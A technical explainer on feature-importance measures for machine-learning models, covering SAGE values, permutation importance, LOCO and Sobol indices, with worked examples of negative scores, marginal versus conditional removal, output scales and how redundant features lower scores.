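A score of 0.5 for $X_1$ is too low by two of the criteria from the first section. Flipping $X_1$ changes the output by 2, the same as flipping $X_3$. Removing $X_1$ from the full set raises the loss by 1, twice its SAGE value, because $X_2$ is useless without it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states more generally that a high or low Shapley score is not by itself a reason to keep or drop a feature. It cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which scores that satisfy all the Shapley axioms are still a poor guide to selecting features.

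### The main properties

SAGE values always add up to the value of the full set of features, which is how much the model reduces the loss compared with always predicting its mean prediction. Each SAGE value is therefore in the units of the loss, and we can read it as a share of that total. We can't read permutation scores as shares in this way, because they need not add up to the model's improvement.

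Features that determine each other exactly, such as the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, get equal SAGE values, even if the model uses only one of them. Knowing one tells us the other, so adding either to a set produces the same restricted model. For the same reason, rewriting a feature on another scale doesn't change its score, provided that the model undoes the change before using it. Covert and colleagues give the example of gene counts and their logarithms. A later section explains how sharing credit lowers the scores of duplicates.

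A feature gets zero if it adds no information about the model's output, whichever other features we already know. As with Shapley effects, a feature that the model doesn't use can still score above zero.

A further property connects SAGE to information theory. Suppose that the model predicts a probability for each class, and that the loss is *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred. Suppose also that the model is optimal, so that its probabilities are the true ones given the features. Then $v(S)$ is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the features in $S$, meaning the amount by which those features reduce uncertainty about the outcome. The SAGE value becomes

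$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq -j} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} I(Y; X_j \mid X_S),$$

where $I(Y; X_j \mid X_S)$ is the conditional mutual information, the further reduction in uncertainty from learning $X_j$ when we already know $X_S$.

In the earlier example, where the outcome is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, a flip provides 0 bits alone and 1 bit once we know the other flip. Each flip's SAGE value is the average of these, half a bit.

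This result matters for the process yardstick because the right-hand side of the formula doesn't depend on the model. An optimal model's SAGE values therefore describe the data, while a real model's do so only approximately, with an accuracy that depends on how close the model is to the optimum. A similar result holds for squared error, where the optimal model's SAGE values are averages of the variance that each feature explains beyond the others. These values equal the optimal model's Shapley effects multiplied by its output variance, but for other models the two measures can disagree, as the next section shows.

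### The sampling algorithm

Because the number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature, Covert and colleagues estimate SAGE values by sampling. Each pass of their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Pick a random row of the data, with its true outcome, and a random ordering of the features.
2. Compute the loss of the mean prediction for this row.
3. Reveal the row's value for the next feature in the ordering. Draw several sets of replacement values for the features that are still missing, run the model on each, and average the predictions.
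4. Compute the loss of this averaged prediction, and credit the newly revealed feature with the drop since the previous step.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the ordering runs out.

A feature's estimated SAGE value is its average credit over many passes. Using random orderings samples the feature sets with exactly the weights in the Shapley formula, so the algorithm doesn't need to calculate those weights. Each ordering also provides a credit for every feature.

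In the example from the first section, the model predicts four people's daily energy use from height and weight. One person is 180 cm tall, weighs 80 kg and has a true value of 27. Before we reveal either feature, we use the mean prediction of 23, which gives a loss of 16. If we reveal height first, we keep it at 180 cm and average the model's predictions over all four people's weights. This gives 24.5 and a loss of 6.25, so height gets a credit of 9.75. Revealing weight as well gives the model's prediction for this person, 26, and a loss of 1, so weight gets a credit of 5.25. In the opposite order the two credits swap, so each feature averages 7.5. The same steps give the other people's averages.

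| Person | Drop in loss | Height's credit | Weight's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 cm, 50 kg | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 160 cm, 70 kg | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 170 cm, 60 kg | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 180 cm, 80 kg | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The last row contains the SAGE values. The second person is shorter and heavier than average, and her true value of 22 is below average. Her height moves the prediction toward her true value and her weight moves it away from it, so the credits cancel. For the third person, the roles of height and weight are reversed.

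*SHAP* is a popular method that gives each feature a Shapley share of a single prediction. If we apply it to the loss on a single row of data instead, we get exactly the credits in the corresponding row of this table. A feature's SAGE value is therefore the average of its SHAP values for the loss, taken over the whole dataset.

Computing SAGE values by averaging SHAP explanations of individual rows is wasteful. An accurate SHAP explanation requires many feature orderings for each row, whereas SAGE can use a different row for each ordering and let the errors average out. In Covert and colleagues' comparison, the SHAP approach took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model runs, though they acknowledge that accepting less precise individual explanations would narrow the gap.

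SAGE is still much slower than shuffling columns. For a network that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Covert and colleagues used 128 sets of replacement values, so one pass takes about 100,000 model runs. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of passes, and a later section covers how to tell when there have been enough.

### Conditional in the definition, marginal in practice

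By the definition, the replacement values in step 3 should follow the distribution of the missing features given the revealed ones. That distribution is different for every feature set, and analysts rarely know any of these distributions. Covert and colleagues therefore copied the replacement values from other rows of the dataset, regardless of the revealed values. This method, called marginal removal, keeps the missing features consistent with one another, because they come from the same row, but it breaks their link with the revealed features.

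With independent features, the two methods agree. With dependent features, they estimate different quantities, which most authors now call *conditional SAGE* and *marginal SAGE*, though some use "observational" and "interventional". The two versions may divide the total very differently, but the total is the same because the restricted models agree when all the features are present and when none are.

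As an example, we return to the four people, now with the model that uses height alone and adds 0.18 to the prediction for each centimetre. Its loss is 1.45, compared with 5.5 for the mean prediction, so there is a gain of 4.05 to divide between height and weight. As before, we assume that average height changes linearly with weight, here by 0.8 cm per kilogram.

| Features in the set | Loss, marginal removal | Loss, conditional removal |
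|---|---|---|
| none | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| height | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| weight | 5.50 | 1.61 |
| both | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| **SAGE value of height** | **4.05** | **2.11** |
| **SAGE value of weight** | **0** | **1.94** |

If a model uses a person's height but not their weight, weight gets exactly zero credit under marginal removal. The algorithm fills in missing heights at random, regardless of weight, so weight never changes a prediction. Under conditional removal, the algorithm fills in heights typical of the person's weight, and the resulting predictions are nearly as good as those from the actual height. Weight then gets almost half of the credit for the model's accuracy.

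Marginal SAGE thus measures how the model uses a feature, and conditional SAGE measures the information in the feature. Weight's conditional value of 1.94 greatly overstates how much this model uses weight. But a model trained on weight alone would also reach a loss of 1.45, so the marginal value of zero greatly understates how informative weight is about energy use.

The same ambiguity can affect an audit for discrimination. Covert and colleagues point out that marginal SAGE may give a sensitive attribute such as race a score of zero even though the model depends on correlated features such as postcode. That zero wouldn't prove that race played no part in the decisions. Nor would a positive score under conditional SAGE show that race is one of the model's inputs.

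With marginal removal, SAGE also loses two of the properties described above. Perfectly correlated features may get different scores, depending on which of them the model uses. The link with mutual information also disappears, because marginal averaging can turn an optimal model into a restricted model that is far from optimal. In the first section, for example, averaging weight out marginally left a higher loss than the best line through height alone.

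Covert and colleagues regard marginal sampling as an undesirable approximation and call for work that would make it unnecessary, though they acknowledge that some researchers prefer it because it gives unused features zero. Gnasso (2026), who works with the conditional version in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, treats neither as better in general. In his view, researchers can legitimately use marginal removal to study what happens to predictions when someone intervenes on a feature, and conditional removal to study information. This seems to be a better description than "approximation", which wrongly suggests that more sampling would bring the zero in the table closer to 1.94.

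The names "marginal" and "conditional" can confuse even specialists. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* notes that the conditional value of a single feature reflects its association with the outcome when we know nothing else, which statisticians would call a *marginal* association. It calls direct comparisons between the marginal and conditional versions meaningless. How to interpret published scores therefore depends on which version the software used. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) observes that implementations typically sample marginally, so their results on real data resemble those of other marginal measures.

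### Later versions and current software

The R package xplainfi, by Burk and colleagues, includes both versions. Its conditional version needs a sampler, a separate statistical model that generates the missing values given the others. One option assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which is fast but works only for continuous features. Others use collections of decision trees and can also handle categorical features. In the package's documentation, mlr-org warns that the choice of sampler can change the results significantly and that there is little evidence to guide it. A conditional SAGE score therefore depends on the sampler as well as the model under study, and a poor sampler can distort it.

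Covert and Lee's Python package, described on PyPI's *sage-importance* page, offers marginal draws and fixed default values, which the page describes as fast but low in quality. It can also use a second model, usually a neural network, trained to imitate the first from incomplete inputs. If the user supplies no true outcomes, the package computes Shapley effects. *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning* (2023) presents a method intended to speed up the conditional version by first learning the causal structure among the variables.

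*Inferring feature importance with uncertainties with application to large genotype data* (Johnsen, Strümke and colleagues, 2023) introduced *Sub-SAGE* for genetic data with very many features. It adds the feature of interest to only three kinds of set: the empty set, each other feature alone, and all the others together. Each kind gets a third of the weight. With 30 features, that is 31 sets for each feature instead of about 537 million. However, the scores no longer add up to the total. In the worked example above, with the unused fourth feature included, $X_1$ and $X_2$ would each get 4/9 instead of 1/2 and $X_3$ would still get 1, so about 0.11 of the total gain of 2 would not be assigned to any feature.

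Johnsen and colleagues assume independent features throughout. Under that assumption, a linear model with squared error has a simple formula. Adding feature $k$, with coefficient $\beta_k$, to any set reduces the loss by

$$2\beta_k\,\text{Cov}(Y, X_k) - \beta_k^2\,\text{Var}(X_k).$$

Because this amount is the same for every set, it is both the SAGE value and the Sub-SAGE value.

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, adapted the method to models that keep learning from a stream of data, such as a system that scores credit applications as they arrive. Their incremental version makes one pass through the features for each new row and blends the result into a running score:

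$$\hat{\phi}_t(j) = (1 - \alpha)\,\hat{\phi}_{t-1}(j) + \alpha\,\Delta_t(j),$$

where $\Delta_t(j)$ is the feature's credit for the latest row and $\alpha$ sets how quickly old results fade. The algorithm keeps a small store of recent rows to supply replacement values. For the conditional version, it also trains a decision tree for each feature and draws replacements from past rows that ended up in the same branch.

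Gnasso's own score uses SAGE's sharing rule with conditional removal and comes with confidence intervals. However, it measures how far each restricted model's prediction is from the full model's output, without using the true outcomes. A feature's score is therefore its Shapley effect multiplied by the variance of the output, and a model with useless predictions could still have features with high scores.

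## Can a feature move the output and still score zero or less?

A feature can account for half the variance of a model's output and still have a permutation importance of zero and a negative SAGE value. This happens when the model uses the feature but its predictions are no more accurate as a result. Output-based scores such as Sobol indices measure how much the feature changes the output, while loss-based scores such as permutation importance and SAGE measure only its effect on accuracy.

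### A model that adds noise to the right answer

Suppose two independent features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. The target is $X_1$, but the model computes $X_1 + X_2$, so $X_2$ only adds noise to a prediction that would be perfect without it. The table lists every possible row, first as it is and then with the sign of $X_2$ flipped.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Target | Output | Squared error | Output after flipping $X_2$ | New squared error |
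|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output has a variance of 2, and each feature contributes 1. Because the model is a plain sum, the first-order index, the total index and the Shapley effect of $X_2$ are all 0.5. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021) use the same sum in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* to illustrate a feature that directly causes half of an algorithm's variability.

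The permutation importance of $X_2$ is zero. Flipping $X_2$ moves the output by 2, from one side of the target to the other, and the error is the same size on both sides. If the noise had a different distribution, shuffling it would change the errors in individual rows but not their average, because shuffling leaves a feature's own distribution unchanged, as Fisher and colleagues note, and $X_2$ has no link with the target to break.

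The example shows that a model can use a feature heavily even when shuffling that feature leaves the error unchanged. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) gives the common but incorrect reading of such a score, which is that the model ignored the feature.

SAGE requires the loss for every set of features.

| Features in the set | Restricted model's prediction | Average loss | Value |
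|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $X_1$ | $X_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | $X_2$ | 2 | −1 |
| both | $X_1 + X_2$ | 1 | 0 |

Adding $X_2$ lowers the value by 1 whether it comes first or second, so its SAGE value is $-1$, which is minus the variance of the target. The SAGE value of $X_1$ is $+1$, and the two values add up to zero because the full model is no more accurate than a constant prediction of 0.

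Permutation importance and SAGE give $X_2$ different scores because, as Covert and colleagues point out, only SAGE averages the predictions before computing the loss. The averaging cancels the noise, so the model without $X_2$ predicts perfectly. LOCO also gives $-1$ here if the retrained model learns the perfect rule.

### What makes a score negative

We can see the general pattern in a model that contains the term $bX_j$, where $X_j$ is independent of the other features and has mean 0 and variance $V$. Suppose that the best coefficient would be $c$, so that $\text{Cov}(Y, X_j) = cV$. Write $R$ for the target minus the rest of the model. The loss is then

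$$\mathbb{E}[(R - bX_j)^2] = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - 2bcV + b^2V.$$

Shuffling the feature removes only the middle term, because the shuffled values have the same variance but no connection with the target. Averaging the feature out removes the last term as well. So

$$\text{PI}_j = 2bcV, \qquad \text{SAGE}_j = 2bcV - b^2V.$$

The feature contributes $b^2V$ to the output variance, so its SAGE value is its permutation importance minus $b^2V$. The table lists all three quantities for $V = 1$.

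| Best coefficient $c$ | Model's coefficient $b$ | Output variance | Permutation importance | SAGE value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the third row, which may be the most surprising, the feature is informative but the model uses it twice as strongly as it should. The benefit of the information and the harm from the exaggeration cancel exactly, so SAGE gives the feature a score of zero even though it has a large effect on the output. As a measure of that effect, zero is a severe underestimate, and the analyst has no minus sign as a warning.

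Permutation importance turns negative only when the model gets the direction of a feature's relationship with the outcome wrong, as in the fifth row. Fisher and colleagues describe a model that treats the two as positively correlated when they are negatively correlated. They consider such models hard to interpret but usually suboptimal, since another model can often predict at least as well without relying on the feature.

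Covert and colleagues prove that no SAGE value is negative if the model is optimal under squared error or cross-entropy. A negative true value is therefore evidence of a flaw in the model, at least for the conditional version of SAGE that the proof covers, but an estimate may be negative by chance. On handwritten digits, permutation tests gave noisy scores, many of them negative, to pixels in the centre of the image, where the digits are.

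Negative scores also make rankings harder to interpret. A feature that the model ignores scores zero under marginal removal, so it ranks above a noise feature that the model uses heavily but that has a negative score. This order is sensible for deciding which feature to drop first, but it is the reverse of how much the model relies on the two features.

### Networks that have learned noise

Overfitting routinely produces models that add noise to their predictions. Linear regression gives an example that we can calculate exactly. Suppose that 100 training rows have 50 independent, normally distributed features and that the target is pure noise with variance 1. Least squares fits coefficients that reduce the average training loss to 0.5, but the average loss on new rows is about 2.02, about twice the loss from always predicting zero.

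| Average for each of the 50 features | Training rows | New rows |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output variance | 2% | 2% |
| Permutation importance | 0.04 | 0 |
| SAGE value | 0.01 | −0.02 |

On new rows, the features' permutation scores are zero, even though together they determine the model's entire output. A neural network with many more weights than rows can fit noise even more closely. If it has overfitted to one noise feature, that feature's permutation importance on test data will be close to zero, while its Sobol index will show that the network relies on it. Its SAGE value will also show this by being negative, but an analyst may miss it by dismissing small negative values as estimation error.

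Scores from the training data show that the model uses the noise feature, because the feature lowers the loss there, but they also make it look like a useful signal. *Permutation Feature Importance* therefore recommends unseen data, and suggests measures that don't rely on error, such as those based on SHAP, for finding out which features the model used. mlr-org's *Model Interpretation* also recommends test data for methods that depend on performance, and finds that the choice matters less for methods based only on predictions. Fisher and colleagues, however, prove that the same data can be used for training and scoring if the class of models is simple enough for the number of rows, though a network that has memorised noise is unlikely to meet that condition. Comparing the two scores is more informative than choosing one, because if a feature is important in training but worthless on new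 rows, the model has overfitted to it.

Researchers don't always want an importance measure to show that a model uses noise. *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* reports 100 repetitions of simulations with forests of 400 trees and five features, at most one of them informative. It found inflated SHAP scores for uninformative features with many distinct values, and calls this a severe bias. It is a bias if the scores are meant to reflect the process that generated the data. But such features offer a tree many places to split, some of which fit the training outcomes by luck, so the forests probably did use them. A positive score would then be correct as a measure of influence on the model's output.

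### When SAGE values equal Shapley effects

In a supplement to their paper, Covert and colleagues compare SAGE with Shapley effects. If the loss is squared error and the model's own output replaces the true outcome, SAGE values equal Shapley effects before division by the total variance. When SAGE uses the true outcome, they find that the two are equal only if the loss is squared error and the model equals the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the best possible prediction from the features.

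The reason is visible in the value of a set. With $f_S$ as the restricted model, Shapley effects use $w(S) = \text{Var}(f_S)$. Expanding SAGE's squared errors gives

$$v(S) = w(S) + 2\,\text{Cov}(Y - f,\, f_S).$$

The last term measures how the model's errors covary with its restricted predictions. If $f = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the errors average to zero at every combination of feature values, so the term is zero for every set. In the noise example, the error is $-X_2$ and the restricted prediction for the set $\{X_2\}$ is $X_2$. Their covariance is $-1$, which changes a Shapley contribution of 1 to a SAGE contribution of $-1$.

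The formula also shows that "only" is slightly too strong. Suppose that the target is $X_1X_2 + X_3$, with independent features equal to $\pm 1$, and that the model predicts $X_3$ alone. The model's errors are uncorrelated with all its restricted predictions, so the two measures agree even though the model misses half of the target's variance. The measures differ when the errors are correlated with the restricted predictions, which happens if the model uses a pattern too weakly or too strongly. In the earlier table of coefficients, the output variance and the SAGE value differ in every row except the one with the best coefficient.

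### Finding corrupted features

A loss-based score falls when a feature stops helping, and Covert and colleagues used this to find faulty data. They trained CatBoost, a classifier made of decision trees, on 36,169 records from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing campaigns, with 16 features per record. The validation and test sets had 4,521 records each. They then kept the model the same and made three faulty versions of the test set. In one they moved every month forward by one, and in the other two they converted the call duration from minutes to seconds or to hours.

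Accuracy fell in all three versions. From that alone, the bank would know that something was wrong but not where. The SAGE values showed where, because the month feature scored much lower in the shifted data than in the validation data, and the scores for duration revealed both changes of unit.

An output-based score might well miss the shifted months, because the model still responds to the month, though the wrong one, and its output could vary about as much as before. The change of units, by contrast, would also lower a Sobol index. A three-minute call becomes 180 in seconds, which the model treats as three hours. Most other calls also end up above the model's highest thresholds, so the output hardly varies with duration.

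The experiment illustrates the method on one dataset, with one fault at a time, and reports no false alarm rate. The method also requires true outcomes, which a bank may receive only weeks after the calls. Its strength is that it compares SAGE values with a reference score. A low value for month could have many causes, but a sudden fall suggests a problem in the data.

### Logits, probabilities, cross-entropy and accuracy

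Classifiers raise a further problem because they have more than one output. A network for two classes usually computes an unbounded number, the *logit* $z$, and converts it into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Software may score the logit, the probability, the cross-entropy or the accuracy of the final decision.

Suppose removing feature A lowers the logit of the true class from 10 to 5 in some row. The probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993, and the decision stays the same. The table compares feature A with two other features on rows that the full model classifies correctly.

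| Effect of removing the feature | A: logit 10 to 5 | B: logit 4 to 1 | C: logit 1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Fall in probability | 0.007 | 0.251 | 0.462 |
| Rise in cross-entropy | 0.007 | 0.295 | 1.000 |
| Fall in accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A ranks first and C last on the logit scale, but the order is reversed on the probability and cross-entropy scales. Variance-based scores square the changes, which exaggerates the differences. A's squared change is about six times C's on the logit scale, while C's is nearly 5,000 times A's on the probability scale. B scores zero on accuracy, the measure used in Breiman's original permutation score, even though the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.73.

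Under cross-entropy loss, a feature can score below zero even if it strengthens nearly all of an overconfident network's correct predictions. When a row's label contradicts the model's confident prediction, removing feature A lowers the loss by about 5, because the model becomes less confident in a wrong answer. On a correctly classified row, removing A raises the loss by only 0.0067. One contradicted row in about 750 is therefore enough to cancel the gain from all the others, and a higher proportion makes the feature's importance negative.

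The choice of output scale can create interactions. Let two independent features be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the logit be $10X_1 + 10X_2 - 5$. On the logit scale the model is additive, and each feature has a first-order index and a total index of 0.5. On the probability scale, setting either feature to 1 brings the output close to 1, so setting the other to 1 as well adds almost nothing. Each first-order index falls to 0.34 and each total index rises to 0.66.

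The *Cramér–von Mises index*, which Bénesse and colleagues adapt to correlated features, avoids the choice between logits and probabilities. It replaces the output with a yes-or-no variable for whether the output lies below a threshold $t$, computes the Sobol index of that variable, and takes a weighted average over thresholds drawn from the model's own outputs. Converting logits into probabilities doesn't change the order of the rows, so the index is the same on both scales. Feature A's drop from 10 to 5 counts to the extent that other rows have logits between 5 and 10. However, the index discards the size of the changes, which matters to a lender who sets interest rates from the probabilities.

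### The case for scoring by loss

A score of zero for the noise feature $X_2$ is an underestimate only if influence means effect on the model's output. MCML (2025) describes permutation importance and LOCO as tests of whether predictions get worse without a feature's information. They don't get worse without $X_2$, so zero is the correct score on those tests. A Sobol index of 0.5 for a measurement that only adds noise would mislead a hospital choosing which measurements to pay for.

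Output-based scores can also fail to distinguish useful features from useless ones. In the noise example, they give both features 0.5, though one is a perfect signal and the other is worthless.

Because the two kinds of score measure different things, some researchers report both. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) measures permutation importance by the rise in error on held-out data over 30 shuffles, and uses SHAP values to show how strongly, and in which direction, each feature moves the predictions. One set of shuffles can also give both an output-based and a loss-based score. In the noise example, shuffling $X_1$ changes the output by 2 in average squared terms and raises the loss by 2. Shuffling $X_2$ changes the output by the same amount but does not raise the loss, which shows that the model uses $X_2$ without benefit.

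## Why does a feature lose importance when others carry the same information?

A weather station may measure the same temperature with ten sensors, and a network may use their readings to predict electricity demand. Most of the network's accuracy could come from temperature, yet each sensor's importance score may be close to zero. Unlike the noise feature in the previous section, the sensor readings do improve the predictions. Their scores are low because of *redundancy*, meaning that several features carry the same information about the outcome.

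### Ten copies of one signal

Let $U$ be a signal with mean 0 and variance $V$, and let the target be $U$ plus noise. The dataset contains $k$ identical copies of the signal, and the network gives each copy a weight of $1/k$:

$$f(X) = \frac{1}{k}(X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_k) = U.$$

No model could predict better from these data, and the signal accounts for the whole output variance, $V$.

Shuffling one copy replaces its value $U$ with a value $U'$ from another row, so the output changes by $(U' - U)/k$. The squared difference between two independent draws averages $2V$, and the noise is unrelated to the change. The permutation importance of each copy is therefore $2V/k^2$.

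In SAGE, revealing the first copy lets the restricted model predict $U$, which reduces the loss by $V$. Revealing the remaining copies doesn't reduce it further. Each copy comes first in a fraction $1/k$ of the orderings, so its SAGE value is $V/k$. Its marginal SAGE value is also $V/k$, because the total is still $V$ and the copies are interchangeable.

For LOCO, we delete one copy and retrain the network. If $k$ is 2 or more, retraining shifts the missing weight to the remaining copies and the new network predicts $U$ exactly as before, so the LOCO importance is zero.

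| Copies ($V = 1$) | Weight of each | Permutation importance of each | SAGE value of each | LOCO of each | Sum of permutation scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The copies' SAGE values add up to the importance of the signal, but their permutation scores add up to less because each one falls with the square of the number of copies.

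Redundancy can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the target and the network both contain another term, $0.5W$, where $W$ is independent of the signal and has variance 1. This term contributes 0.25 to the output variance, a quarter of what the signal contributes. $W$ has a permutation importance of 0.5, a SAGE value of 0.25 and a LOCO score of 0.25. With ten copies of the signal in the data, $W$ ranks above each copy on all three measures.

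The scores in the bottom row correctly measure the effect of changing or removing a single sensor. Permutation importance is only 0.02 because the output hardly moves when one sensor's reading changes and the other nine stay the same. LOCO is zero because removing one sensor and retraining loses no accuracy. But shuffling all ten columns together raises the loss by 2, so both scores severely underestimate how much the signal shared by the sensors influences the output. The same thing happens in the scikit-learn example from the first section, where a classifier with 97 percent accuracy appeared to have no important features.

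### Why networks spread weight over duplicates

The training data don't determine how a network divides its weight among identical columns. With two copies, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) produce the same prediction on every real row, but the permutation scores are 2 and 0 for the first pair of weights and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second.

How a model divides weight among copies of a feature depends on the training method, particularly its *regularisation*, meaning any device that discourages extreme fits. The most common device is weight decay, which adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$ to the loss. Putting a total weight of 1 on one copy gives a penalty of $\lambda/2$, while spreading it evenly over $k$ copies gives $\lambda/(2k)$, the smallest penalty of any division.

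Training by gradient descent moves the weights toward this even division. The gradient for a weight in the first layer is the input value multiplied by an error signal from the hidden unit. Identical inputs into the same unit therefore receive the same gradient $g$ at every step:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\,(g + \lambda w_j),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If we subtract the updates for two copies, $g$ cancels, and the gap between their weights shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$. After enough steps the weights are nearly equal, however deep the rest of the network is. Without weight decay, the gap stays as it was at the random start, which is often small compared with what the network goes on to learn.

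Dropout on the inputs, which switches off random inputs during training, also favours spreading weight across the copies, since a network that relies on one copy fails whenever that copy is off. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights is the same for any split between the copies with the same total, such as $0.5 + 0.5$ or $1 + 0$. Under that penalty, the permutation ranking of the duplicates may depend almost entirely on the starting weights.

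### Why LOCO and conditional permutation fall to zero

Redundancy affects retraining and conditional replacement scores in the same way. *Disentangled Feature Importance* proves that, under squared error, LOCO for an optimal model and half the conditional permutation score both equal $\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(f \mid X_{-j})]$, the numerator of the total Sobol index. A model retrained without $X_j$ has only the other features, so its best prediction is the mean of $f$ given those features, and its loss rises on average by the variance of $f$ around that mean. Replacing $X_j$ with a random conditional draw doubles that rise, as in the first section. Under other losses the two scores can differ.

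If another column contains a copy of $X_j$, fixing the other features also fixes $X_j$, so its total Sobol index is zero whatever its coefficient. More data won't change this, because zero is the true value of the index. Conditional permutation also gives zero importance, because it replaces each value of $X_j$ with itself.

A feature can be redundant without being a copy of another. *Disentangled Feature Importance* gives an example in which $X_1$ is the square of $X_2$. If the model uses only $X_1$, LOCO and conditional permutation give both features zero importance, even though all the predictable variation comes from them. $X_1$ gets zero because $X_2$ determines it, and $X_2$ gets zero because the model doesn't use it.

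When the overlap is only partial, the scores shrink gradually. For a linear model,

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(X_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_{-j}]\right)^2\right],$$

which is the squared coefficient times the variance that the other features can't explain. For normally distributed features, one partner with a correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the score. A correlation of 0.8 removes 64 percent, and a correlation of 0.99 removes 98 percent.

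Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, extended this to $p$ equally correlated features. They construct each feature by adding one unit of its own independent variable to $\Delta$ units of every other feature's variable. The features are independent at $\Delta = 0$ and identical at $\Delta = 1$. On a square-root scale, the two scores are

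$$\sqrt{\text{PI}_j} = \beta_j\sqrt{2\,\text{Var}(X_j)}, \qquad \sqrt{\text{LOCO}_j} = \beta_j(1 - \Delta)\sqrt{1 + c}.$$

Here $c$ is the fraction of the removed feature's coefficient that each remaining feature takes on after retraining. With three features and $\Delta = 0.5$, the correlation between any two is 0.83. LOCO is then $0.36\beta_j^2$, compared with $\beta_j^2$ for independent features. Permutation importance rises from $2\beta_j^2$ to $3\beta_j^2$, but only because this construction increases the variance of each feature.

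Bladen and colleagues conjectured their formula for $c$ from simulations. The formula can be proved for large samples, because $c$ equals the coefficient on each remaining feature in a regression that predicts the removed one. They checked the theory with 3 to 12 features, 20 to 2,000 rows and ten values of $\Delta$, running each combination 100 times. Linear models matched the theory closely, except that LOCO was too high when there were few rows and many features. Random forests followed the same trends less closely, and both of their scores fell below the theoretical values when the features were independent.

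Their conclusion that collinearity leaves permutation importance largely unaffected seems to contradict the $2V/k^2$ derived above, but their theory assumes that every feature keeps its true coefficient as the correlations grow. In the sensor example there is only one signal, and the network divides its coefficient among the copies. So correlation lowers a linear model's permutation scores only if it leads the model to give each feature less weight.

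### How large the distortion is

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) use the term *correlation distortion* for a score's dependence on how strongly a feature is correlated with the others. Their example is a linear model in which all features have variance 1, $X_1$ has the coefficient $\beta$, and each of the other $d - 1$ features has the coefficient $\gamma$.

| Coefficients | Features | LOCO of $X_1$ | Shapley value of $X_1$ |
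|---|---|---|---|
| only $X_1$ matters ($\gamma = 0$) | independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| only $X_1$ matters ($\gamma = 0$) | identical | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
| $X_1$ is irrelevant ($\beta = 0$) | independent | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ is irrelevant ($\beta = 0$) | identical | 0 | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

The paper gives $\gamma^2d^2$ for the last entry, but $d$ equal scores of that size would add up to far more than the output variance, $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$. The Shapley value here divides the loss reduction as conditional SAGE does for an optimal model. In the second row it shrinks in proportion to the number of duplicates, so it reduces the distortion without removing it. In the last row it overstates a feature's influence. With ten features and $\gamma = 1$, a feature with a coefficient of zero scores 8.1.

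The simulations in *Disentangled Feature Importance* compare the measures at correlations of 0.2 and 0.8. Each dataset had 2,000 rows, and random forests of 500 trees estimated the regression functions. The results are averages over 100 repetitions. In the simplest model, the target is $5X_1$ plus noise, and one of nine irrelevant features, $X_2$, is correlated with $X_1$. The exact values follow from the definitions:

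| Measure | $X_1$ at 0.2 | $X_1$ at 0.8 | $X_2$ at 0.2 | $X_2$ at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 24 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 24.5 | 17 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Disentangled importance | 24.5 | 17 | 0.5 | 8 |

The simulated scores agreed with this pattern. At a correlation of 0.8, the LOCO score for $X_1$ dropped, while its scores on the other three measures stayed at 16 or more.

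In another of the models, the target is $5\cos X_1 + 5\cos X_2$ plus noise, so both features matter equally. As the correlation between the features rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the variance of the signal increases from 10.4 to 16.2 because the two terms increasingly move together. Each feature's exact LOCO score falls from 5.0 to 3.0, while its exact Shapley value rises from 5.2 to 8.1. Verdinelli and Wasserman also saw the two measures move in opposite directions when they simulated this model. *Disentangled Feature Importance* reports that its estimated Shapley values were much too low here. This must be an estimation error, because exact Shapley values add up to the variance of the signal by definition.

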